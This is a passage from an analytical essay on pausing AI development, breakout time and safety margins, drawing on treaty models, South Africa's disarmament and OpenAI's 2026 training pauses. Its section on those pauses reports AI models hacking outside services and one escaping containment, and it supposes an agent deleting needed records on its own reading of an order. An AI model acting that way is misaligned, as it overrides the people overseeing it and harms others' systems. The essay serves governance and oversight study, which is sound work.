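After a year, a cheating follower would start only about 18 percent faster than at the beginning of the halt, but its catch-up time would be 28 percent shorter, because the extra capacity helps most in the slow last stretch. The visible gap between the two countries' best models would stay the same throughout. A response that takes ten months would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later, even though nobody had broken the agreement.

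### The critical window

Gan then asks how long both countries would want to stay in such an agreement. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out unanswered. A country caught in time ends up in the race, so if p is the chance of catching it, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. That is no better than the 2.5 from complying once p reaches about 32 percent.

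Monitoring has to provide that 32 percent chance within the window, which is the catch-up time minus however long the other country needs to restart. Discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month, so:

1 − e^(−m × window) = 0.32, which gives m × window = 0.383

A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring. But neither country will accept monitoring that costs more than it gains from the pause, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Monitoring costs 27m, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the leader can restart instantly, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to either country. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause.

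Halving the cost of monitoring shrinks the critical window to 3.45 months and lets the agreement hold until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9. By then, less of the planned 36-month pause remains than the follower would need to catch up, so the model no longer applies. Doubling the cost widens the window to 13.79 months, which is more than the follower needs to catch up even on the first day, so the agreement never starts. Slow restarts also make the agreement end sooner. At the original monitoring cost, it holds until month 14.8 if the leader takes one month to restart, and until month 10.9 if the leader takes two.

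Gan's test is whether a country would gain on average by cheating, which is a weaker standard than a positive safety margin. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent, a country that tries anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success. Even with the most monitoring the two countries would pay for, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time. A principal who needs to be able to stop a restart should want far better odds.

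### Which assumptions matter

The inputs are illustrative, as Gan says repeatedly. The values of the outcomes are invented. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements.

In Gan's model, the time the follower needs to catch up shrinks during a pause only because computing power is assumed to keep growing. If neither country added any, the follower would need just as long in month 24 as on the first day. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan takes the six-month doubling from data on the computing power used to train AI models since the early 2010s, which is different from the number of chips a country has installed. The figure is still reasonable for a world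 without a pause, since Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, which means doubling about every seven months. Companies might well order fewer chips during a pause, and Gan's model leaves that out.

The follower's dependence on the leader matters almost as much. If diffusion supplies 41 percent of the follower's early progress instead of 81, the follower would need 7.6 months to catch up at the start of the halt, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, no diffusion and the same six-month lag catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. The time the leader would need to get from the bottom of the capability scale to the top hardly matters. Doubling it from 18 months to 36 moves the end of the agreement from month 18.9 to month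 19.1.

The end point is a weaker part of the argument. Gan counts a breakout as successful when the follower passes the leader's frozen level. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the follower gets ahead, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The breakout would therefore fail if success meant reaching the top first.

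The exact date also depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. The invented values assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, while Gan's simulation of the same race gives 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would at first rather fall behind than restart, so its threat to restart is not believable, and an agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder version with a 28 percent risk, the pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

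Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast, and nobody should plan a treaty around it. The finding that catch-up time shrinks is more robust, since it depends only on growing computing power and a follower that does some research of its own. The model leaves out forgetting and staff departures, which makes its catch-up times too short. It also leaves out any outside research that reaches the follower during the pause, which makes them too long. The second omission is probably more serious for an organization that keeps its AI agents in storage.

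### Setting breakout time on purpose

A September 2026 proposal would design an AI pause around a chosen breakout time, as negotiators did with the 2015 Iran deal. Its target is two to three years, compared with one year for Iran. Breakout time here is the time needed to build an AI that can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The target is longer mainly to allow for error, because AI models help build their successors, which speeds up progress and makes it hard to predict. If breakout is estimated at three years but actually takes one, governments still have time to act. They might not if the estimate is one year and it takes four months.

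The proposal would adjust both how capable the permitted models are and how many chips one organization may hold. A pause that permits a stronger model can have the same breakout time if it allows fewer chips. If someone leaks a more efficient training method, the authority running the pause would consider lowering the permitted capability level again.

Meeting the target would require reversing some AI progress. In September, the proposal's author thought self-improving AI was one to two years away and wanted to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author puts the best open models six to eight months behind, so destroying the weights of every closed model would raise breakout time to between 18 and 32 months. The actual figure would probably be lower, because the developers would remember how they had trained the models. Deletion alone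 might therefore miss even the two-year minimum, and limits on chips would have to make up the difference.

MIRI's draft treaty keeps the chips and lets countries go on using existing AI models, while inspectors check that nobody trains new ones above the limit. Scher and colleagues concede that this leaves breakout time shorter than it could be. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories and suppliers behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They judge that, with good monitoring, the extra time is not clearly worth losing every useful AI service.

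That judgment depends on inspectors keeping their access, which they lost in Iran. Under the MIRI treaty, a country that expelled its inspectors would still have its chips, and other governments would have only satellites, informants and threats to rely on. If the chips were gone, those governments would have years to respond, even if they learned nothing for the first few months. Keeping the chips is reasonable only if governments can act quickly after losing access, and their record on Iran and North Korea is not encouraging.

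The treaty includes measures to keep breakout time from shrinking. Its governing council, initially the United States and China, could cap yearly chip production at a level that lets countries replace worn-out chips and expand only modestly. This would remove most of the growth that shortens breakout time in Gan's analysis. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms and more efficient chips. In an emergency, its technical body could change the training limit immediately, and the change could last up to thirty days without the council's approval.

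A country leaving the MIRI treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, and in that time hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. This gives the countries that stay time to make sure the leaver cannot build dangerous AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months. Finke is concerned with a member that needs to leave because an outsider has bought enough chips to draw level and is starting to build a data center.

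Finke bases the four-month notice period on construction times. The fastest completed data center for frontier AI took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale, about the output of a large power station, will take 12. A member that gives notice as soon as an outsider begins construction can be free to resume development by the time the building is ready. If it notices the construction late, it may still be bound by the halt when the building is ready. The notice period is fairly short compared with those in other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

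A notice period does not slow anyone willing to cheat, so inspectors should not count it in the safety margin.

Finke's figure will also go out of date. He notes that construction could get faster if the smallest data center covered by the agreement becomes easier to build. At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, an outsider in two years could use about 11,000 chips to match a run that needs 100,000 today, and a data center that size should take less time to build. Four months' notice could then be too long for a member trying to stay ahead.

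## Whether preserved capacity makes a halt incomplete

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a country could end its large training runs, admit inspectors and still keep nearly all its AI chips. A strict critic might say that the country had only half stopped, while its government would reply that it had done everything it agreed to do. The same dispute can arise over any halted organization, and managers who are marked down for keeping capacity will be tempted to destroy it.

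### The argument, premise by premise

The case for counting kept capacity against a halt has three steps:

1. A principal orders a halt to prevent a result.
2. An organization that could restart faster than anyone can respond still has that result available.
3. Its halt has therefore not done what the principal ordered.

The first premise holds for orders meant to prevent the harm that comes from reaching an end point. A year's pause in building a bomb is worth much less if the builders could finish within two weeks of resuming. The premise mostly fails when the activity itself causes the harm. If a city orders a factory to stop dumping dye into a river, and the factory keeps its pumps and starts again after a year, the city has still had a year of clean water. The premise also fails when a board pauses a project for 60 days only to look into a complaint.

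The second premise is sound, but whether it applies depends on the principal as much as on the organization. Suppose a plant has a breakout time of 40 days, and a daily meter cuts its board's response time from 51 days to 22. The safety margin rises from minus 11 days to plus 18. By this argument, the meter has made an incomplete halt complete, and the halt will be incomplete again if the meter breaks. This is a sensible way to judge how safe the board is, but a strange way to judge the plant's managers, since nobody at the plant has changed anything.

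The third step is the weakest, because it moves from the purpose of an order to what the order requires. If a patient takes every pill a doctor prescribed and the infection returns because the dose was too low, the treatment has failed even though the patient followed it completely. Similarly, a halt with a negative safety margin may be inadequate without being incomplete. To show that it is incomplete, a critic also has to show that the order required the organization to give up the capacity.

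Sometimes an order to halt clearly implies that capacity must be removed too. If a ministry tells a laboratory to stop growing a virus "so that it cannot escape", and the staff switch off the incubators but leave live samples in an unlocked freezer, few people would say they had obeyed. But it is risky to let a halted organization work out what its principal meant. An AI agent told to stop a purchasing project might delete supplier records that the firm needs for its taxes, reasoning that the order's purpose required it. A principal who wants capacity removed should therefore say which capacity and by when.

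### Orders that include removal

The obvious objection to counting capacity is that the order was to stop, not to dismantle. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, avoided that dispute by requiring both. *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, a treaty annex published by the OPCW, the organization that enforces the treaty, contains the rules for production plants.

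A country must stop production at once and close its plants within 90 days of joining. To close a plant, crews disconnect the production equipment, fit blank plates to pipes to keep chemicals from getting in or out, and cut off road and rail access for heavy transport. After that, staff may do only safety maintenance and may not replace process equipment. The country must then destroy the plants. The original members had ten years to destroy those that made the most restricted chemicals, such as nerve agents.

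Under the treaty, inspectors also rate each of these plants by the tonnes of chemical agent it could make in a year, and a country must reduce its total capacity in stages. If a country with 1,000 tonnes of yearly capacity has stopped all production but destroyed only 400 tonnes of that capacity, it has fully met its duty to stop production but has met only 40 percent of its duty to destroy capacity.

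Preserved capacity therefore makes a halt incomplete under this treaty, but only because the text requires destroying that capacity. The treaty is a good model for principals who care about capacity, but it doesn't support the idea that every order to stop implies an order to dismantle.

### Permitted uses and the conversion test

Much of what a halted organization keeps also has legitimate uses. The pumps in a nerve agent plant could be used to make pesticide, and its chemists could work almost anywhere in the chemical industry. If all of this counted against the halt, a country could not finish disarming without closing its chemical industry.

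The convention deals with this by comparing the plant with its peaceful neighbors. In exceptional cases, a country may convert a weapons plant to civilian work instead of destroying it. Under Article V of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than an ordinary peaceful plant that doesn't handle the most restricted chemicals. Translated into breakout time, the test is roughly:

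breakout time of the converted plant ≥ breakout time of a comparable ordinary plant

The test measures only the head start left over from the forbidden work. Suppose an ordinary pesticide plant would need 14 months to start making a nerve agent. A converted plant that would need nine months fails, even if inspectors could respond in two months. A converted plant that would also need 14 months passes, although it still has some latent capacity.

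To get approval for the conversion, the country must destroy all the specialized equipment and remove the features that distinguish the buildings from ordinary ones. It must also explain how it will prevent what the OPCW calls "standby" capability. For ten years after the conversion, inspectors can go anywhere in the plant at any time.

The annex sets a lower standard for plants that a country temporarily converts to destroy its old chemical weapons. A converted plant must take at least as long to reactivate as one that is closed and under maintenance. The lower standard is reasonable because the country has to destroy the converted plant later anyway.

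The conversion test's detailed conditions cover equipment, buildings and chemicals but not people. A plant run by chemists who spent 20 years making nerve agents could pass an inventory check and still go back to weapons work faster than other chemical plants could.

The test's other weakness is that the neighbors may also be dangerous. Suppose any firm that rents 1,000 chips could start a forbidden AI project in 60 days, and regulators need 90 days to respond. A halted firm that would also need 60 days has no head start, so it passes the test, but its safety margin is minus 30 days, like everyone else's. Regulators would then need to control chip rental in general, because singling out the halted firm would achieve very little.

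### How irreversible is irreversible enough?

The standard for nuclear disarmament is much vaguer. In 2000 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) agreed on 13 practical steps toward disarmament. Under the fifth, as quoted in a University of York project description, the "principle of irreversibility" should apply to nuclear disarmament and related arms reductions, but the step does not specify how hard a reversal has to be. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, trace the principle to arms talks between Washington and Moscow in the 1990s.

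Governments have recently paid for work on that question. Britain funded the York project from 2022 to 2024. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament 2025* (2025) announced the fourth annual meeting on irreversibility, a principle it described as still underdeveloped.

Much of the recent research treats irreversibility as a scale of how costly and difficult rearming would be. At the low end, a country dismantles its bombs and keeps everything else. Toward the high end, it also dismantles the plants, skills and institutions behind them, which Ritchie calls "unmaking" the weapons complex. This is an improvement on a yes-or-no test, but a principal can't use the scale alone to decide how much dismantling is enough.

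Another definition in this literature does set a threshold, counting disarmament as irreversible enough if a country could not reverse it without others finding out. Inspectors could apply this definition, but it covers only the detection part of response time. Other governments detected North Korea's restart of Yongbyon but did not prevent it.

Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, thinks the principle of irreversibility is a mistake. In *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), he argues that a country that has built nuclear weapons once could build them again, and more easily the second time. The time and cost of rebuilding are matters of degree, so he considers it dishonest to demand disarmament that nobody can reverse.

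Ford is right that no halt is irreversible in the strict sense, but researchers who rate reversibility on a scale already accept this. If a scoring system counted only irreversible halts as complete, no halt would ever be complete, and a country that had melted down its last warhead would get the same score as one that had only switched off a reactor.

### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished devices and part of a seventh when President F.W. de Klerk ordered their destruction on February 26, 1990, according to NTI, a nonprofit that tracks weapons programs. It joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the program until March 1993, and IAEA inspectors checked the dismantlement between April and August that year.

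South Africa gave up a lot of capacity. *South Africa* (2023), an archived brief from the time of the inspections, reports that the government said it had destroyed all the weapons components, drawings and computer software. Waldo Stumpf of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation wrote that the program's facilities had already moved to non-nuclear commercial work before the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

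But South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium, the hardest ingredient to make. NTI estimates that each device contained 50 to 60 kilograms, or 300 to 360 kilograms for all six, and the country still has highly enriched uranium for civilian use. It also still had the program's workforce, which *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (Buys, 2007) puts at about 230 people when the program ended, around half of whom worked directly on the explosives or weapons.

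Inspectors and governments generally treat South Africa's disarmament as complete, though it would score much lower if the capacity it kept counted against completeness. According to South African History Online, the IAEA reported in 1994 no sign of any sensitive component that South Africa had not destroyed or converted to peaceful use. The agency was judging the country against its duties under the NPT, which allows a state without nuclear weapons to hold highly enriched uranium if inspectors can monitor it. A low completeness score would not have shown how quickly South Africa could have rebuilt a bomb, which was a separate question.

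Removing capacity can also make a halt harder to verify. When South Africa destroyed the records of its bomb program, it made the bomb harder for a future government to rebuild, but inspectors then had more trouble working out how much uranium the country had produced and had to reconstruct the history from thousands of pages of other documents. A principal who rewards an organization for destroying its records may lose the best evidence of whether it has declared everything.

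Dismissing the staff carried a similar risk. Most of them stayed on after the program ended to take the bombs apart, so a scoring rule that deducted marks for keeping weapons engineers would have penalized the state for employing the people who were carrying out the halt. The state then tried to turn the weapons plant into a commercial business, but this failed and the plant closed in 1993. Some employees moved to a state arms company, and others lost their jobs.

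In March 1994, 16 former employees threatened to sell secrets "to the highest bidder" unless they got better severance terms, and the employer obtained a court order to stop them. Buys later surveyed former staff and found that 71 percent of those laid off were very dissatisfied, compared with 8 percent of those transferred.

Dissatisfied staff do not necessarily sell secrets, and those laid off may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their answers. But the threat was real. Laying off a weapons engineer lengthens the breakout time of the program that lost him but could shorten another program's. Transferring staff to useful work looks like the better policy, even though it preserves more of their skill at home.

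### Capacity as a hedge

Ford also argues that countries disarm further if they can reverse the decision. After the Cold War, the United States dismantled thousands of warheads but kept some retired ones intact in case relations with Russia worsened. He thinks that without this reserve, the country would have cut its deployed weapons more slowly and might have stopped sooner. Similarly, the American military accepted a test ban in 1963 on condition that the country stay ready to resume testing. Nobody can check what would have happened without these hedges, but the claim is plausible.

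If parties will accept a halt only when they can keep some capacity as a hedge, counting that capacity against them may prevent any halt. This is a good reason to permit some capacity, but it should still be recorded. Each party could use its hedge to break out, so the other needs to know how large it is.

In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell went further and proposed basing disarmament on this hedge. Countries would scrap all their nuclear weapons but keep a regulated ability to rebuild them. A country tempted to break out would know that its rivals would rearm too, so it would gain nothing. Schell wrote that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation" (quoted in Ford, 2010, *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*).

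Ford found an early version of the idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946. The report proposed spreading the international authority's plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could do the same. Schell applied this idea to a world that already had large arsenals. A reader complained in The New York Review of Books that its reviewer, Lord Zuckerman, had ignored this argument about deterrence and treated Schell's book as a simple call for a treaty.

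Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, agreed with Schell that the ability to rebuild would outlast the weapons. He compared this ability to the Swiss army, which he said did not really exist but could exist tomorrow if Switzerland decided so today. But he expected it to make the world more dangerous. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he predicted that a dozen or so countries would have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of each other's nuclear plants to attack. In a serious crisis, each would assume the others were about to rebuild. The first country to get a few weapons could use them to destroy its rivals' plants, or threaten to do so unless they surrendered.

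An example shows where Schell and Schelling disagree. Countries A and B can each rebuild a weapon in 60 days. A starts in secret, and B finds out on day 20 and starts too. A has its first weapon on day 60 and B on day 80, so A is the only armed country for 20 days. Schelling is right if A can use that time to destroy B's plant or frighten B into stopping work. Otherwise A has gained little, and Schell is right.

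Keeping both countries more ready would not shorten A's lead, and B would lose its warning. If each could rebuild in 10 days and B still took 20 to notice, A would have a weapon on day 10 and B on day 30, so A's lead would still be 20 days. B would find out 10 days after A was armed. In the slower case, where rebuilding takes 60 days, B finds out 40 days before A is armed, which leaves time for diplomacy or sanctions. Faster detection would shorten A's lead. Hiding B's plant to protect it from attack would make the lead less useful, but inspectors would be trying to rule out hidden plants.

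Schelling's critics think he underestimates inspectors and other governments. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replied that strong enforcement would weaken the incentive to rebuild, since a country has less need to race if it expects other countries to stop a cheater. Schelling also pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, but a real government would probably guard such a stock heavily, and inspectors could look for the guards and fences.

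No group of nuclear powers has ever disarmed together, so there is no direct evidence. Schelling's argument is stronger as long as detection is slow and plants are easy to destroy. Schell's plan becomes more workable if the parties deliberately ensure that rebuilding stays slow, because everyone then has time to notice and react. Ford thinks the ability to rebuild could help countries make further cuts even if it could not keep a world without nuclear weapons stable.

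Schelling also wrote in his essay that the right answer to whether a country "has the bomb" is a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date. A country that could build one bomb in 60 days and no more for a year is a different problem from one that could build one in 60 days and 20 within 90 days, though both have the same breakout time to a first weapon.

### Mistaken halts

The chance that a halt was a mistake is a strong reason to preserve capacity, but it does not justify leaving that capacity with the halted organization. Outside keyholders can hold the keys to encrypted model weights until a restart is authorized, and equipment can be kept in a warehouse on the same terms.

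Suppose a chemical plant can't run without six custom-made valves, which take 120 days to replace. If a separate company stores them in a guarded warehouse, the plant's managers would need 120 days to restart without permission, but with the owners' permission they could have the valves back in two days. Anyone reporting how reversible a halt is should therefore give both times.

Outside storage works well for valves and files but badly for people. A team of chemists, for example, would not keep its skills intact through two years away from the work. For staff, the choice is usually between a faster unauthorized restart and a slower authorized one. The right choice depends on how likely it is that the halt was a mistake and how much harm a breakout could do.

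### Three scoring rules

Principals who grade halts could treat kept capacity in at least three ways:

- The deduction rule takes marks off the completeness score for all kept capacity.
- The separate rule reports completeness and reversibility side by side.
- The filter rule takes marks off only for capacity that has no permitted use or that makes the safety margin negative.

The deduction needs a formula. A simple one is:

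score = share of the order carried out − ½ × share of capacity counted

The weight of one half is arbitrary, and so is any figure for the "share of capacity", because there is no natural common unit for chemists and furnaces. The capacity of chemical weapons plants can be measured in tonnes a year because they all make similar products. For most organizations, someone would have to invent the weights, and managers would dispute them.

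Here are four invented halts, each with a principal who needs 30 days to respond:

- **Pause as ordered.** The board orders a 60-day pause and tells the managers to keep everything. They do, and could restart in one day.
- **Reassigned staff.** The firm stops for good and sells its equipment. Its engineers, who make up 60 percent of its capacity, move to a permitted product that customers actually buy. A restart would take 90 days.
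- **Idle team.** Everything is the same, except that the engineers stay on the payroll with nothing to do. A restart would still take 90 days.
- **Secret copy.** The board orders the firm to stop and to delete its code. The firm stops, but hides a copy of the code, which makes up 10 percent of its capacity. It could rent everything else and restart in two days. Without the copy it would need 60 days to rewrite the code.

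The last row of the table gives the secret copy as it looks to a board that believes the firm has deleted everything.

| Halt | Deduction rule | Separate rule (completeness, safety margin) | Filter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause as ordered | 50 | 100%, −29 days | 50 |
| Reassigned staff | 70 | 100%, +60 days | 100 |
| Idle team | 70 | 100%, +60 days | 70 |
| Secret copy | 45 | 50%, −28 days | 45 |
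| Secret copy, as the board sees it | 100 | 100%, +30 days | 100 |

The deduction rule does worst. It gives 50 points to managers who kept everything because the board told them to, only five more than it gives managers who hid a copy of code they had promised to delete. The firm that reassigned its engineers could also easily raise its score from 70 to 100 by firing them. The board would gain little, since its margin is already 60 days, and it might end up with angry former employees, as South Africa did.

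The filter rule avoids that mistake. It doesn't penalize the reassignment of engineers, because their new work is real and the margin is positive. But it also lowers the score for the obedient pause, because the kept capacity makes the margin negative. The board could fix this by exempting anything it had ordered the firm to keep. The score would then rise to 100, and a board that looked only at the score would no longer see that the firm could restart 29 days before anyone could stop it.

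The filter rule's treatment of the idle team is also doubtful. The idle team scores 30 points worse than the reassigned one, although both would need 90 days to restart. If the new product uses the same skills, the reassigned engineers will stay in practice while the idle ones forget, so after a few years the reassigned team could restart faster despite its better score. Paying idle engineers is some evidence that the firm hopes to resume, unless they are only working out their notice. But that is evidence of intent, and managers could easily hide it by giving the team a token project.

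The filter rule is also hard to apply to spare equipment. Suppose a plant keeps two permitted reactors, either of which could make a banned compound in ten days. Removing only one would leave the margin negative, so an inspector who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither is the cause. Inspectors would have to test combinations of items, and a large organization would have a great many combinations.

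The separate rule gives the most accurate picture of the first three halts. It shows that the pause is complete and unsafe, and that both groups of engineers leave the same margin today. Its main fault is that it doesn't produce a verdict, so a busy board may read "100%" and stop there, or be unable to say which of two halts is better. It also can't show that the board accepted the negative margin in the first case unless someone adds a note.

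Under all of the rules, the firm gets top marks until somebody finds the secret copy. After that, the separate rule works best. Completeness falls because the firm carried out only half of the order, and the margin falls because it could restart in two days. Under the other two rules, the firm loses 50 points for disobedience and another five for capacity, but five is far too few given how much faster the copy makes a restart. Even the separate rule leaves out the most serious consequence, which is that the board can no longer trust the firm's other declarations. Until inspectors have checked those, the board should assume that the firm may have kept more than the code.

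A principal should therefore report the two figures separately, and call a halt incomplete because of kept capacity only when the order required removing that capacity. The report should also state who allowed any remaining capacity and until when. For the pause, it might read: "The order was carried out in full. The safety margin is minus 29 days, which the board has accepted until March 1." If March 1 passes and the board has neither lifted the halt nor ordered the firm to give anything up, the board, not the firm's managers, is responsible for the negative margin.

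## Estimating breakout time for an AI-run organization

A board that accepts a safety margin of minus 29 days is relying on somebody's estimate of how fast the organization could restart. In an AI-run organization, that estimate should not come from the agents the board has halted. Whoever makes it can work through seven steps:

1. Fix the end point. A training run can be going again within hours but need another three months to produce a finished model, so a principal who fears only the finished model has much more time.
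2. List everything a restart would need, including things the organization doesn't own but could buy, rent or download.
3. Estimate how long each restart task would take if the organization keeps the relevant asset, and how long if it loses it. For a lost asset, use the fastest substitute.
4. Work out which tasks must wait for others, and find the critical path, the longest chain of tasks.
5. Give a range, because most of the durations are guesses.
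6. Subtract the response time, using the short end of the breakout range and the longest plausible response.
7. Repeat the estimate on a schedule, and immediately if something important changes, such as the release of a powerful open model.

How often the estimate should be repeated depends on how fast the margin is shrinking. An 18-day margin that falls by 3 days a month will be gone in six months, so a yearly review would come too late.

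### An invented example

An invented advertising firm uses AI agents to write and send personalized text messages to voters. A dozen people maintain the system, and the agents do everything else. The owners have ordered the firm to stop. They choose the first live campaign as the end point, and five tasks stand between the firm and that result:

| Asset | Restart task if the firm loses it | Days if kept | Days if removed |
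|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Train the model again | 0 | 90 |
| Computing | Rent chips from another provider | 0 | 14 |
| Credentials | Replace the passwords to its accounts | 0 | 2 |
| Staff | Hire and train a dozen people | 0 | 60 |
| Contracts | Sign up phone companies to carry the messages | 1 | 45 |

The tasks can all run at the same time. Afterwards the firm needs 3 days to check that the messages reach the right people, so:

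breakout time = longest of the five tasks + 3 days

If the firm keeps everything, its slowest task is getting the phone companies to reactivate its account, which takes one day, and breakout time is 4 days. The owners' response time is 30 days, because they read the sending records every 14 days, need 10 more to meet and decide, and then need 6 to get the accounts closed.

The next table shows what happens if the owners remove various assets. The last two columns apply if the firm can replace its weights by downloading an open model and adapting it in 5 days.

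| Assets removed | Breakout time (days) | Safety margin | Breakout time with an open model | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −26 | 4 | −26 |
| Credentials | 5 | −25 | 5 | −25 |
| Computing | 17 | −13 | 17 | −13 |
| Contracts | 48 | +18 | 48 | +18 |
| Staff | 63 | +33 | 63 | +33 |
| Weights | 93 | +63 | 8 | −22 |
| Weights and staff | 93 | +63 | 63 | +33 |
| All five | 93 | +63 | 63 | +33 |

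Removing each of the five assets on its own adds 89, 13, 1, 59 and 44 days to the breakout time, a total of 206, but removing all five together adds only 89. The firm can hire people while it retrains the model, so the extra delay from dismissing the staff depends on what happens to the weights. It is 59 days if the firm keeps them, zero if it has to retrain them, and 55 if it can download a replacement.

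The availability of substitutes affects the estimate most. The open model cuts the delay gained by deleting the weights from 89 days to 4, which turns a comfortable margin negative even though nothing inside the firm has changed. Owners who had also dismissed the staff would still have a margin of 33 days. The dismissals looked pointless in the first estimate, but they protected the owners in case they had overestimated the delay from deleting the weights.

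The figure for staff could be just as wrong. Suppose good coding agents could take over the maintenance work within a week. The owners could then delete the weights, dismiss everyone, cancel the computing and revoke the passwords, and the firm would still be running again in 17 days. If they canceled only the phone contracts, restarting would take 48 days. With a 30-day response time and a 3-day check, the owners need at least one task that takes more than 27 days even by the fastest route. Removing anything else is a backup in case they have misjudged that task.

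The contributions would add up if the tasks had to run one after another. This can happen in an AI-run organization because the agents may do the restarting. If only the firm's own agents could negotiate with the phone companies, negotiations could not begin until the model was back. Losing both the weights and the contracts would then mean 90 + 45 + 3 = 138 days instead of 93. But the owners shouldn't count on the extra 45 days, since a person or a rented model could probably negotiate too. With the open model, the total would be only 53 days even if the tasks ran in sequence.

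A single number also doesn't show how uncertain a margin is. Suppose phone companies have taken anywhere from 25 to 70 days to sign new customers. Canceling the contracts then gives a breakout time of 28 to 73 days and a margin of −2 to +43 days, so breakout could be faster than the response despite the +18 in the table. If hiring and training take 40 to 90 days, dismissing the staff as well raises the breakout time to 43 to 93 days. Even the shortest breakout time is then 13 days longer than the response time, which is a much better reason to dismiss the staff than the 15 days this adds to the central estimate.

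### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI halted part of its work twice in 2026, and the dates are public. People still run the company, but its assets are much the same as the advertising firm's.

The first pause came after OpenAI's models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face and four other services in July. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for good results.

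*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. Nothing suggests that OpenAI gave up any weights, chips or staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compared OpenAI with its rival Anthropic and concluded that neither was stopping. A partial halt like this preserves capacity better than a total one, because staff stay in practice and machines stay in use on related work.

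OpenAI first restored a restricted way for models to execute code. Staff then reviewed the halted workloads one by one, prioritizing safety and alignment research when moving work into more secure environments. Meanwhile, on August 7, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused more internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

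By August 18, smaller training runs had resumed, but many Astra workloads and the largest planned reinforcement learning run were still paused. OpenAI first wanted more evidence that its safeguards worked and that the models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

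OpenAI decided on a second pause on September 25, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), and ended it on October 1. A research model had gained limited internet access on September 20, according to *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026). *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (KSL) dates this to September 2, probably by mistake, since a Fortune headline on September 26 placed the incident "just last weekend". The Fortune article, *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), adds that the summer's security upgrades had proved insufficient.

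This time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon reported that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI develops. Outsiders cannot easily check that condition for resuming, because it depends on the company's own confidence. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more testable condition, requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company said it was still building towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use.

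Some AI agents kept working between the incident and the restart. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its defenses and fixed the flaws they found. On October 1, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during training.

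OpenAI's restart after a six-day pause shows only that its breakout time was no longer than six days. The company chose when to restart and spent the pause on repairs that an organization in a hurry would have skipped, so its breakout time could have been much shorter, even an hour.

The inference is further limited because the dates cover the time to restart training, not the time to finish a model. The resumed training also differed from the earlier training, which had allowed some internet access. A principal would learn much more from the time between the decision to restart and the first working run, but the dates of the pause do not show this.

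### How long OpenAI takes to respond

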